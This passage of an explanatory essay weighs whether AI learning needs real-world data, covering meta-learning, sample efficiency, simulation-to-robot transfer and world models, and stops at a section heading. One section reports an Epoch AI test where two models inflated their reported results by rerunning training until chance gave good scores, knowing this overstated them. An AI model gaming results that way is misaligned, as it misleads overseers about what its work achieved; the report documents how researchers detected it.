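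Suppose the tasks are coins. Half of the training coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the learner has to predict the tosses of a new coin. The first toss is a head. A 90% coin produces heads nine times as often as a 10% coin, so the probability that this is a 90% coin is now 0.9. The best prediction that the next toss will be a head is therefore

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

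No procedure does better on average with these coins, but the same learner fails with a fair coin. Each head multiplies the odds of a 90% coin by nine and each tail divides them by nine, so only the difference between the two counts matters. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, one side leads by about 80 on average, which makes the learner practically certain that the coin is heavily biased toward that side. It gives that side a 90% probability on the next toss and is wrong half the time. More tosses don't help, because no sequence could lead it to conclude that the coin is fair.

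A learner trained on coins of every bias, all equally common, would learn Laplace's rule of succession, which Yudkowsky used in his reply to Chollet. After seeing one head, the learner gives another head a probability of 2/3, which is a slightly worse guess for the 90% and 10% coins. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, its prediction is very close to 0.5.

A meta-trained network's assumptions come from its training tasks. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* points to a formal connection with Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner starts with a prior (a set of probabilities for the possible situations) and updates it on evidence. Meta-training gives the network such a prior, and the no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learner needs one.

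However, the training tasks don't have to resemble the real ones on average. If one training coin in 1,000 is fair and the rest are as before, 20 tosses with ten heads make the ideal learner about 96% certain that the coin is fair. It can recover from thinking something unlikely, but not from training that left the possibility out. (A real network only approximates the ideal learner, and it may never pick up on something so rare.)

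A company that does all its meta-learning inside a data centre has to choose the range of training tasks, P, itself. People disagree about whether it can choose a range that includes something close enough to the work it wants the system to do outside the data centre.

### Silver and Sutton on experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton make a general case for learning from real problems. Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that developers have nearly used up the human data good enough to improve a strong system, and that a system that keeps improving will soon outgrow any fixed method of generating synthetic data. They propose that systems learn instead from experience, meaning data that an agent generates by acting in an environment and observing what happens. One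 of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

They also want rewards to reflect consequences. If an expert rates an answer before anyone has acted on it, the system can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. For example, a rating from someone who has eaten a cake is a better signal than a rating from someone who has only read the recipe.

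In their most interesting argument, Silver and Sutton use history to support their claim that a machine without real-world data would become an "echo chamber" of what people already believe. A machine that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one that had learned from experts 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments.

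The history is good evidence that physics needs observations, which the data processing inequality would lead us to expect anyway. It is weaker evidence about the ability to learn. A baby born in Newton's time had much the same brain as one born 5,000 years ago, so the change was mostly in what people had observed, written down and taught.

Silver and Sutton don't require feedback to come from the physical world either. AlphaProof's environment is a proof checker, and they suggest that a search for stronger materials could take its rewards from a simulator. Their paper therefore supports the view that learning needs an outside signal in general, but needs contact with the physical world only for some subjects. But they also point out that, although agents trained in simulators mastered Go, poker and StarCraft, this approach did not carry over to open-ended problems that lack a single, precisely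 defined reward.

### Reed on recognising a better learner

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion in an isolated data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible but will have to wait until companies have put AI to work throughout the economy.

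Reed starts from the premise that AI systems become good at what they practise, and that for most jobs they have nothing to practise on. The internet contains an enormous amount of code, which is what programmers produce, but for negotiation or management it contains mainly commentary and advice. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He says Anthropic's Claude, for example, writes compellingly about the card game Dominion but isn't great at its strategy.

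Reed thinks a more sample-efficient learner would not solve this problem, because even a thousandfold improvement is useless if the relevant data don't exist. He doubts that simulation could supply the data, because automated researchers would have no way to tell whether their simulated practice resembled the job, and some of the information would not exist until customers reacted. To show how much test scores can overstate real performance, he says that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming test.

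The data are missing only until the system starts work. A new diplomat has no record of her own negotiations either, so she relies on related experience and learns from her first month on the job. The obvious reply to Reed is that a system doesn't need every skill at the start if it can learn on the job as quickly as she does.

Reed anticipates this reply, and his answer is his most important argument. Researchers who want a better learning algorithm need problems on which to compare candidates. If all the problems come from inside the data centre, they will pick whichever algorithm does best on those. Similarly, a company that owned only coins that land heads 90% or 10% of the time would choose the learner that predicts 0.82 over Laplace's rule, and every test it could run would confirm its choice. Reed adds that human learning evolved on a diverse set of problems, all of them real.

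Reed allows some exceptions. An AI company needs programming and some legal and marketing work itself, so it can practise those in-house. It could also build factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but he regards this as another slow and expensive way of joining the economy.

### Patel on sample efficiency

A system with better sample efficiency needs less experience once it starts work. Dwarkesh Patel compares people with language models on this measure in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. At 2,000 words an hour, a person has taken in about 200 million words by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, or roughly 50,000 to a million tokens for each of those words. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data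 for their cars, even if the teenager's first 16 years count as training.

Larger models need less data, so a developer might hope to close the gap by adding parameters. Patel checks this with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to a large number of training runs. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens,

loss = c + a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ,

where a, b and c are constants, α is about 0.34 and β about 0.28. If a developer has divided a fixed computing budget between parameters and data in the best way, the parameter term is β/α, or about 0.82, times the size of the data term. An infinite number of parameters would remove the parameter term altogether. The data term could then be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. Since the data term grows only slowly as data shrink, this would let the developer cut the data by a factor of 1.82 to the power 1/0.28, which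 is about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, and it is tiny beside a gap of 50,000 or more.

Another objection is that evolution did most of the human training in advance. Patel replies that the human genome takes up about three gigabytes, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes, so the genome is too small to hold a trained network of that size. He thinks evolution more likely found a good learning procedure. If so, evolution was a kind of meta-learning, with each lifetime as one task.

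Counting tokens exaggerates the gap somewhat, because no person learns a hundred languages and the law of fifty countries. But Patel finds the same inefficiency when developers add a single skill to a pretrained model. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write sample answers and marking guides. Companies accept the cost because they can spread it over billions of uses.

All this supports the speed claim but isn't evidence for or against the necessity claims. Patel postpones the question of whether AI researchers that learn so inefficiently could still discover how to learn efficiently.

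### Davidson's reply

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that AI systems could probably become at least about as sample-efficient as people before anyone has to collect data about most jobs outside AI research. He accepts that models now learn from far more data than people do, five to six orders of magnitude more according to a footnote in Forethought's newsletter version. But he expects AI systems to take over AI research first, because a company can study that work in-house. The automated researchers would then design the more efficient learner. His argument is therefore compatible with nearly everything that Patel measures about current methods.

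He replies to Reed that learning algorithms transfer much better than the networks they produce. AlphaZero's training procedure works for both chess and Go, even though a network that has learned chess can't play Go well. Researchers developed the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. The human ability to learn evolved on the savannah, and people now use it to study string theory.

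These examples differ in strength. Chess and Go both have exact rules and a definite winner, so transfer between them is relatively easy. The Transformer is a famous success, but many other designs never spread as widely. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that reinforcement learning algorithms often transfer poorly to new environments. The human brain is Davidson's best example, since people can do string theory even though life on the savannah did not select for it. But that is transfer from real problems to abstract ones, and an algorithm developed in a data centre would have to transfer in the opposite direction.

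Davidson also argues that a company can test for transfer, which evolution never did. It could develop algorithms on programming and mathematics, then try them on World of Warcraft, accounting software and old government IT systems, as well as a few real-world tasks. It would keep only the algorithms that worked on all of these.

Using those few real-world tasks is a concession to Reed, and the remaining disagreement is about how many are necessary. Comparing two learners takes much less data than training one. If a new algorithm beats the old one on 70% of real jobs, it would win about 21 in a trial of 30. An algorithm only as good as the old one would win 21 or more about 2% of the time. A company could arrange a trial of that size without first deploying AI in every school and shop, so Reed's argument doesn't establish that such wide deployment has to come first.

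A test on 30 real jobs can provide some evidence, but an algorithm that wins on 55% of jobs would need several hundred trials to stand out. If automated researchers tried 1,000 useless algorithms on the same 30 jobs, about 20 would win on at least 21 by luck. The company would then need new jobs, because the old ones would have become another benchmark to overfit. Some trials would also be slow, because it takes years to find out whether someone has run a company well.

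### Delays that Davidson expects

Davidson does expect a shortage of data to slow the intelligence explosion in two ways. One is that models will learn new machine learning methods less well than current ones until something else makes up for the missing data. Models learn today's methods from millions of tutorials, posts and programs written by people, and no such material will exist for a method that AI has just invented. He calls the effort of making up for this a "paradigm tax".

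The other delay concerns data quality. Developers can now improve training data by hiring better experts or filtering out bad text. Once models surpass the best people, the models will have to construct better examples from scratch. Davidson thinks they can, because it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it.

He argues that neither delay would stop progress from accelerating. In his illustration, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, then one month to reach superintelligence. If the shortage makes each step 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes six weeks, so the second is still much faster.

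This depends on the delay shrinking in proportion to everything else. If each step instead required a three-month real-world trial, the steps would take seven months and four months, and no later step could take less than three, however intelligent the researchers became. Davidson's assumption is reasonable for experiments that run entirely on computers, but much less so for experiments that have to happen in the physical world.

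A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised the separate problem that the explosion may be unable to start until AI reaches roughly human sample efficiency. Good researchers need judgement about which ideas are promising, and in a fast-moving field they have to update it from very few examples. Davidson had already addressed this in his footnotes. He expects that people will at first keep doing the parts of the research where data are scarce. AI could also make up for poor judgement by constant testing and long deliberation, though this would slow the research considerably.

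### How long the real-data stage would take

Only Davidson gives figures. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the end of the intelligence explosion. He would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion itself.

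Reed doesn't say how many years this stage would take, but he expects it to be laborious and expensive. He rejects the forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario by several AI researchers and forecasters, that fully automated coding would lead within a year to AI vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task. He still thinks the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years. Patel doesn't say how long this stage would take either, though he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote. Silver and Sutton call the move to learning from experience imminent and describe agents that learn over months or years, but they don't estimate how long such agents would take to cover most jobs.

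Davidson's 300 years would consist of 1,000 separate stretches of four months, so none could show how a decision made in the first week had turned out a year later. This hardly matters for a bookkeeper or a call-centre worker, because most results arrive within days. An architect or a drug developer learns a lot from outcomes that take years, and more cameras would not make those arrive sooner. Old records could supply some of these outcomes if the companies had kept them and would share them.

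Davidson is more uncertain about whether firms will share their data than about the recording. A firm's data often set it apart from competitors. He suggests that an AI company could train a separate model for each firm and promise to use it nowhere else, although each model would then learn more slowly than one trained on every firm's data. He also thinks that once one firm in a competitive industry has adopted AI, the others won't be able to refuse for long.

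### Practising on invented tables and brackets

TabPFN is a good test of whether a learner can train on invented problems and then handle real ones. It predicts missing answers in tables, such as which patients have a disease, based on their test results. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained it on more than 100 million artificial tables (*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, 2025). For each table, a program made up a random web of causes and effects, generated values from it and chose one column as the answer. TabPFN received some rows with their answers and had to predict the answers for other rows.

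TabPFN applies the coin exercise to tables. Given the rows of a real table whose answers are known, it predicts the answers for the remaining rows in a single pass, without any change to its parameters. On real classification tables with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning.

For this kind of problem, then, a learner doesn't need to practise on real tasks. The result fits Davidson's plan on a small scale, because the network acquired its way of learning from invented data and then needed only a modest number of real rows for the facts. But people who had worked with real tables designed the generator, and they made sure it produced familiar nuisances such as missing values and irrelevant columns. Real practice still helped. In *Real-TabPFN*, Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025) continued the training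 on a small, carefully chosen set of real tables and made the predictions substantially more accurate.

Language models can also benefit from invented data. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models on formal languages, such as sequences of correctly nested brackets, before any English. To close brackets in the right order, a model must keep track of which are still open, and readers of long sentences do something similar. A billion-parameter model given this start reached the same loss on ordinary text as one without it, with a third less training in total.

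In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found larger savings. They first trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data generated by simple algorithms, which made up as little as 0.1% of the total. The models then needed 55% as much natural language, 67% as much code or 86% as much informal mathematics to reach the same loss as models trained without it.

Training on data with no content about the world can therefore make a model learn more efficiently from data that have some. This is evidence for learning to learn in a data centre, but the effect is modest. Needing only 55% of the text is an improvement by a factor of 1.8. Closing Patel's gap would take roughly 20 improvements of that size, and nobody knows whether so many exist or whether their effects would multiply. The models were also small, and they still got all their knowledge of English from English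 text.

### A learning rule that a machine discovered

DiscoRL comes closer to what Davidson has in mind, because it produces a new learning algorithm. In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how an agent changes after each experience, and people normally write that rule as equations. A Google DeepMind team that included Silver replaced those equations with a neural network, the meta-network (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). It started with random parameters, so its first updates were useless.

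The team then created a large population of agents, each in its own environment, which all used the same meta-network to learn. After the agents had learned for a while, the team measured how well they performed and calculated how small changes to the meta-network would have improved the result. The team used this calculation to adjust the meta-network, then repeated the process. The agents also made extra predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. Some of these anticipated important events, such as large rewards.

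The researchers discovered one rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. They then used it, unchanged, to train new agents in two other collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They discovered a second rule, Disco103, by adding those two collections to the training set. They tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, three games not used to discover either rule. Across these tests, DiscoRL beat or competed with the best rules that people had designed. It also worked for agents much larger than those used to discover it.

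So a learning rule can transfer to games with very different images and controls, as Davidson's argument requires. The rules also got better as the researchers increased the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments, as Reed would expect. But all the environments were programs with a clear score. The experiment tested transfer between digital tasks and doesn't show how well the rule would work in a job with no score.

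The kind of variety in training matters too. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in ColorGrid, a puzzle in which the layout of a grid affects what each move does. A grid with n cells on each side has (n²)! possible layouts, which is 362,880 for a three-by-three grid, and each cell can carry any reward. Agents did better on new tasks when they trained on more layouts or more reward functions, but only a diverse mixture of both closed the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

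If this holds more widely, a million programming exercises that all reward passing a test might not prepare a learner for work with a different kind of goal. A company would have to vary its tasks in every way that real jobs differ. It can learn many of those differences from written descriptions of jobs, but it may miss some.

Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of searching for learning algorithms, including asking a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to propose them as code. A language model typically needs to test tens of candidates, whereas the evolutionary search that produced Lion, an algorithm for training networks, evaluated 30,000 in a single run. The model found effective algorithms with few trials, provided that it started from a good one. This suggests that AI can already refine existing methods with little testing. Davidson's plan may require something more original,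 since he isn't sure that the current way of training models from scratch can reach human sample efficiency.

### Epoch AI's test of AI researchers

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a learning method that was new to them. According to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the group chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

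GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. However, it made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol had also built the method from previously published techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, even though their working notes indicated that this would inflate it. Claude Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This is an example of Goodhart's law on a purely digital task with a clear measure of success, where Reed would expect the least trouble. However, the researchers detected the inflation by examining the models' work, without any evidence from outside the computer.

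The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the test mainly measured whether they could carry out a known idea. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method but abandoned it after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original. Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and executing them remain bottlenecks.

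The test covers a single invention, and Owen and Bye say that the models scored far better than models from a year earlier would have. The test is evidence that the automated researchers in Davidson's plan did not yet exist in October 2026, but it has little bearing on whether they would need real problems once they did. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes the agents' current limits to a lack of creativity and judgement. It lists the need for data from real-world experiments among the bottlenecks that may appear only after developers overcome those limits.

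## Whether simulation can replace physical practice

DiscoRL's agents learned to play video games and didn't need those skills anywhere else, but a robot that practises in a simulated kitchen eventually has to work in a real one. If the practice carries over, machines can acquire physical skills as fast as computers can run the simulation, and the need for real-world contact becomes a much smaller obstacle.

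### From simulator to robot

To train a robot in simulation, engineers first write a simulator with equations for how solid objects move and collide, along with the robot's weight, joints, motors and cameras. They then vary the physics at random, a technique called domain randomization, so that friction, weights and motor delays differ from one simulated robot to the next. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy, the program that chooses the robot's next movement from its sensor readings. Finally, the engineers copy the policy to a physical robot and measure how much worse it does there. The drop comes from the reality gap, the differences between the simulator and the real environment. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) explains that these differences exist because every simulator is an approximation.

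Suppose a robot has to flick a block across a table so that it stops on a mark. A block that leaves the hand at speed v slides a distance of

v² / (2μg),

where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At one metre per second, the block slides 10.2 centimetres if μ is 0.5 and 12.7 centimetres if μ is 0.4. A policy that practised only at 0.5 will overshoot by 2.5 centimetres on a table at 0.4, even after a million simulated flicks.

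If friction varied between 0.3 and 0.7 in training, the policy might learn to push the block slowly all the way to the mark, which works on any of the tables but takes longer. Or it might learn to watch how far its first flick sends the block. If the block slides 12.7 centimetres, the friction is 0.4, and the policy can adjust the next flick accordingly. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) finds both strategies in real systems, along with a third, measuring the robot and correcting the simulator.

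Randomization protects only against differences somebody thought of. Some methods widen the ranges automatically as the policy improves, but *Physical AI* (2026) points out that even these vary only the parameters engineers selected. The learner that had seen only heavily biased coins had the same problem when given a fair one.

### Why walking transfers better than folding

Legged walking is the clearest success for simulation. Rudin and colleagues (2022) trained thousands of simulated copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, at once. The copies learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty, and the policies worked on the physical robot. According to Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything*, the company Figure trained its humanoid to walk in a similar way, through millions of attempts by a virtual copy.

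Simulators used to train robots have still needed real measurements. Tan and colleagues (2018) found that randomizing the simulator's physics was not enough to get a four-legged robot walking, and they had to improve their model of its motors first. Hwangbo and colleagues (2019) replaced the motor equations for ANYmal, another four-legged robot, with a neural network trained on measurements of the real motors. Drones that beat human champions at racing also trained in a simulator that engineers had corrected using data from real flights.

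Walking suits simulation because a foot touches the ground at only a few places, the ground is usually firm, and physicists have long known the equations for rigid bodies. A robot can also correct a slightly wrong step with the next one. Handling objects is harder to simulate because the forces between a fingertip and an object change very quickly and depend on surface details too small for the simulator to include. *Real2Render2Real* (2025) adds that many common simulators don't conserve energy or momentum, and that engineers often have to tune the contact properties by hand.

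Soft objects are harder still. A cloth can take an enormous number of shapes, its folds hide much of it, and a camera can't show how stretchy it is. Matas and colleagues (2018) trained a robot arm on simulated cloth, then tested it on real cloth without further training. It succeeded about 90% of the time at the easiest task, but only 40% at folding diagonally and 47% at hanging the cloth up. Robot hands can do better with rigid objects. An OpenAI robot hand trained in randomized simulations manipulated a real Rubik's Cube.

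More simulated practice does not necessarily improve performance in the real world. After 2.5 billion frames of training, an agent called DD-PPO could navigate simulated buildings almost perfectly, but He and Xu report that the skill did not transfer to real buildings. A little real practice can make a large difference, however. James and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm to grasp objects in simulation, and it succeeded in 70% of real attempts. After 5,000 real grasps, it reached 91%, about as good as a system that had learned from 580,000 real attempts, so simulation had replaced more than 99% of the physical practice.

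Such savings have changed some minds. The roboticist Eric Jang avoided simulation on principle for three years, then reversed his position (evjang, 2021). One advantage he mentions is that researchers can easily regenerate a simulated dataset whenever they change their code. Many teams now use both simulated and real data. In one experiment that *Physical AI* reviews, combining simulated data with real demonstrations raised average success on six real tasks from 45% to 83%.

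### Worlds learned from recordings

Engineers can train a simulator instead of writing one. A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next from what has happened so far and what the agent does. It learns physics from recordings, so it can in principle learn how cloth folds without anyone writing equations for cloth.

Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2025, learned a model of the video game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. The agent then practised only inside that model, never in the game itself. When the researchers put it in the actual game, it sometimes mined a diamond, which takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, though it succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts.

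V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, applies the idea to robots. It learned from over a million hours of internet video, then from under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. To pick up an object, it predicts the results of many possible movements and chooses those that should bring it closest to the goal. According to He and Xu, it did this in laboratories that were not in its training data. Another system, DreamGen, generates videos of robots at work and infers the movements in them, which gives other robots more examples to imitate. However, any mistakes in the generated physics become part of the training data.

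Learned models also improve predictably. *RoboJEPA* (2026) finds that a robot world model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as training computation increases. But a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will succeed, because a small error in the position of a cup's handle can matter more than a large error in the appearance of the wallpaper.

All these models depend on recordings, and the recordings of robots and everyday life are a form of contact with the physical world. V-JEPA 2 needed very little robot experience because it had already learned from a million hours of video filmed by people. Its success is evidence against the body claim, at least for learning how objects behave, but supports the contact claim.

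### LeCun's case for learning by watching

The V-JEPA models follow a design by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks that language models are the wrong route to human-like intelligence. LeCun often points out that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models take in from text. Infants learn much about how objects behave before they can talk, and events that seem physically impossible surprise them. LeCun therefore wants machines to learn by predicting what happens next in video. He wants them to predict a summary of the scene rather than every pixel, because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move.

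The evidence from blind people suggests that the comparison of data volumes is the weakest part of this case. Each video frame is also nearly the same as the one before, and in his own design LeCun treats most of the detail as not worth predicting. The argument about infants is stronger, because it concerns something children learn by watching and people seldom write down.

Watching also has limits, so *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes combining it with action. Learning from observation, which the paper calls System A, can absorb huge amounts of data, but it can't choose which data to collect next and struggles to distinguish causes from coincidences. System B learns from action, as toddlers do when they learn to walk by crawling and wobbling instead of copying adults. It can discover new solutions, but it needs many attempts. System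 A can reduce that number by giving System B a compact description of the scene and predictions of what each action will do.

A third part, System M, would decide when to watch, when to act and what to learn from. Engineers now make those decisions by choosing the data and the order of training, and the finished model learns almost nothing after its release. Dupoux and colleagues suggest finding a good System M through meta-learning modelled on evolution, with each lifetime as one trial. Nobody has yet built the whole system. Running enough lifetimes on physical robots would be extremely slow, so the proposal would probably need simulation.

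### Levine's case against surrogate data

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, is more sceptical of substitutes. In an essay, he uses "surrogate data" to mean simulation, videos of people, and recordings from hand-held grippers that people use to collect examples without a robot. Levine argues that such data help only with behaviour that works in both the surrogate and the real setting. A stronger model also gets better at telling the two settings apart, so it may learn them as separate tasks. Engineers can hide the differences, but that withholds information the model could have used. Levine accepts surrogate data as a supplement to real robot data but not as a replacement.

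Pilots seem to be a counterexample, since they learn a great deal in flight simulators. When Patel raised this in an interview, Levine replied that a pilot knows the real goal is to fly an aeroplane full of passengers. In his view, a model trained on both real and simulated data has no such goal, and is more like someone trying to master a video game about flying. He thinks a model has to learn from a lot of real data before it can make good use of simulation.

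One reader objected that the essay was close to a tautology, because the real thing is obviously the best practice, and that the useful question is how much of it a learner needs. Tennis players, for example, develop most of their skill in drills before facing strong opponents. Another reader thought simulators might improve quickly enough that models would keep mistaking them for reality, as people already do with generated images. A third pointed out that engineers build some things into simulators, such as conservation laws, that are true of the world and won't hold a learner back. Levine replied only that many readers had found the essay obvious, with half thinking it obviously right and half obviously wrong.

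The first objection is the strongest, and experiments have begun to address it. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, which Levine co-wrote, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) found that videos of people helped a robot only after it had trained on enough robot data. In *UniWAM* (2026), human recordings similarly started to help at about 1,000 hours of training data. Both results fit Levine's view that real data teach a model how to use other data, but they also suggest that the share of robot data could shrink once a model has enough of it.

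### How much real data robots use in 2026

The largest recent systems rely heavily on substitutes for robot data, but not on simulation. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that first learned from over 100,000 hours of recordings made with hand-held grippers in homes, shops, factories and offices. It then trained on about 10,000 hours of mostly robot data, some 7,200 of which Xiaomi collected itself. After further training on an average of fewer than ten hours of examples per task, it succeeded in 75% of attempts at four difficult tasks, compared with 40% for an earlier leading model.

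This counts against the idea that most of the data must come from robots. It doesn't show that simulation can replace physical practice, because people were handling real objects in all of those 100,000 hours.

Gains from more data seem to follow regular patterns. *EgoScale* (2026) used between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video recorded by people. Each doubling of the data reduced prediction error by about the same amount, and robots' performance improved as the error fell. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success kept rising as robot data increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

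Improving robots by collecting more data can be expensive. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) measured how often a robot succeeded at tasks unlike those in its training. The success rate rose from 17.1% with 300 hours of data to 27.3% with 5,000 hours and 44.1% with 30,000. If each tenfold increase in data kept adding points at the rate seen between 5,000 and 30,000 hours, reaching 90% would take about 4 million hours. At the average rate over the whole range, it would take about 75 million. These extrapolations are rough, and the comparison did not hold computing power fixed, but they show why companies look for cheaper sources of data.

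The number of demonstrations a robot needs can rise steeply as a task requires more precision. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations to train a simulated arm to put a peg in a hole. Their fitted curve implies that 90% success takes about 2,300 demonstrations if the gap around the peg is 10 millimetres, 300,000 if it is 5, and nearly 30 million if it is 4. The two larger figures are extrapolations far beyond the few thousand demonstrations they tested. Adding a camera to the robot's wrist made greater precision possible, so more data is not always the best remedy.

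### What robots learn on the job

Robots can also improve by practising a task, which needs far less data than learning everything in advance. In *π∗0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence had robots fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes, then trained their control model to prefer actions that had worked better than expected. This more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso and the hardest laundry task. Two rounds of 300 attempts each, without human corrections, raised successes per hour by 50% for folding T-shirts and shorts.

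Later experiments used more robots. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on 16 robots doing eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea. The policy reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of practice.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 robots on five tasks, such as folding clothes and packing a phone into its box. The robots' average success rate was 36.3% after they learned from demonstrations and 81.0% after people had corrected their mistakes. The robots then practised without corrections. When one failed, the system searched for successful attempts that had passed through a similar situation and trained more on those. This raised the average success rate to 97.3%, which was 16.7 percentage points higher than people achieved when operating the same robots by remote control. The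 researchers tested every policy on two robots that had contributed no training data.

People still reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt succeeded, so the signal came from outside the model. The number of robots also mattered. On two of the tasks, practice with only eight robots made the policy worse, possibly because it produced too few successes to learn from. But one training run with 96 robots took less than a working day, so a shortage of physical experience slows a company with a hundred robots much less than it slows a single robot.

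Adding robots helps less when the remaining failures are rare. It Can Think's *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* describes a Xiaomi nut-inserting robot that took about four months to improve from 90.2% success to 98%. A robot with a 90% success rate fails about once in ten attempts, so engineers soon have plenty of failures to study, but at 99.9% they see only about one failure per 1,000 attempts.

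### Simulated miles and road miles

By 2020, the self-driving company Waymo had reported about 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation, or 750 simulated miles for every real one. Simulation replaced less real driving than this ratio suggests, because engineers create many simulated drives from recordings of real ones. For example, they might make a cyclist turn a second earlier and check whether the car still stops.

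In a simulator, a self-driving car can practice handling a known danger thousands of times without hurting anyone. Simulation is less useful for finding a danger that nobody has recorded, or for estimating how often one occurs. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at Tesla for five years, has said that every extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in that time.

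Showing that a car is safe also takes real miles. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n per mile. It would therefore need about 300 million miles without one to show that it is no worse than human drivers. A simulator could cover that distance in weeks, but its crash rate would depend on how its programmers had modeled other drivers. The need for road miles delayed driverless taxis by years but did not prevent them, which fits the speed claim.

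### Whether a good simulator already contains the skill

A sceptic can accept these successes and still object that learning from simulation is circular. A simulator good enough to teach a robot to fold shirts must already contain the knowledge of how shirts behave, and somebody had to get that knowledge from real shirts. Levine similarly told Patel that experience a system creates for itself lets it rehearse but "doesn't allow you to learn more about the world". Information about the world has to enter through a programmer's equations or through the recordings that train a world model.

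The objection is correct about facts. If nobody has measured the table, no amount of simulated flicking will reveal whether its friction is 0.4 or 0.5, as we would expect from the data processing inequality. A learned model has the same limit. An agent inside it can combine recorded events in new ways, and may do better than the people in the recordings, but it can't reliably find out what happens when it does something unlike anything they did. It may also learn to exploit a mistake in the model, then fail when it tries the same thing on a robot.

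Training in simulation can produce skills that the simulator's builders didn't know how to program. Engineers who know the laws of motion and the strength of every motor still don't know how to make a robot walk over rubble. The simulator for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, determined which control policies would work, but a computer still had to find one.

A simulator doesn't need to match the real environment exactly, as long as it covers a range of conditions that includes the real ones. Engineers who trained walking robots did not know how slippery each floor would be, so they trained the policy on many kinds of simulated floor. The robot could then work out which kind it was on after a few steps, and those steps were the only physical practice it needed. This works only if engineers know what might vary and can simulate each possibility reasonably well, which they can do for most floors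 but not yet for most fabrics.

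## What cannot be known without experiments or markets

Engineers can simulate a slippery floor because physicists have already worked out the laws of motion and friction. Scientists often have to discover new laws, and people disagree about how much observation this takes. Yudkowsky has argued that an intelligent enough mind would need very little, while the technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks reasoning may be only a small part of science.

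### Three frames of a falling apple

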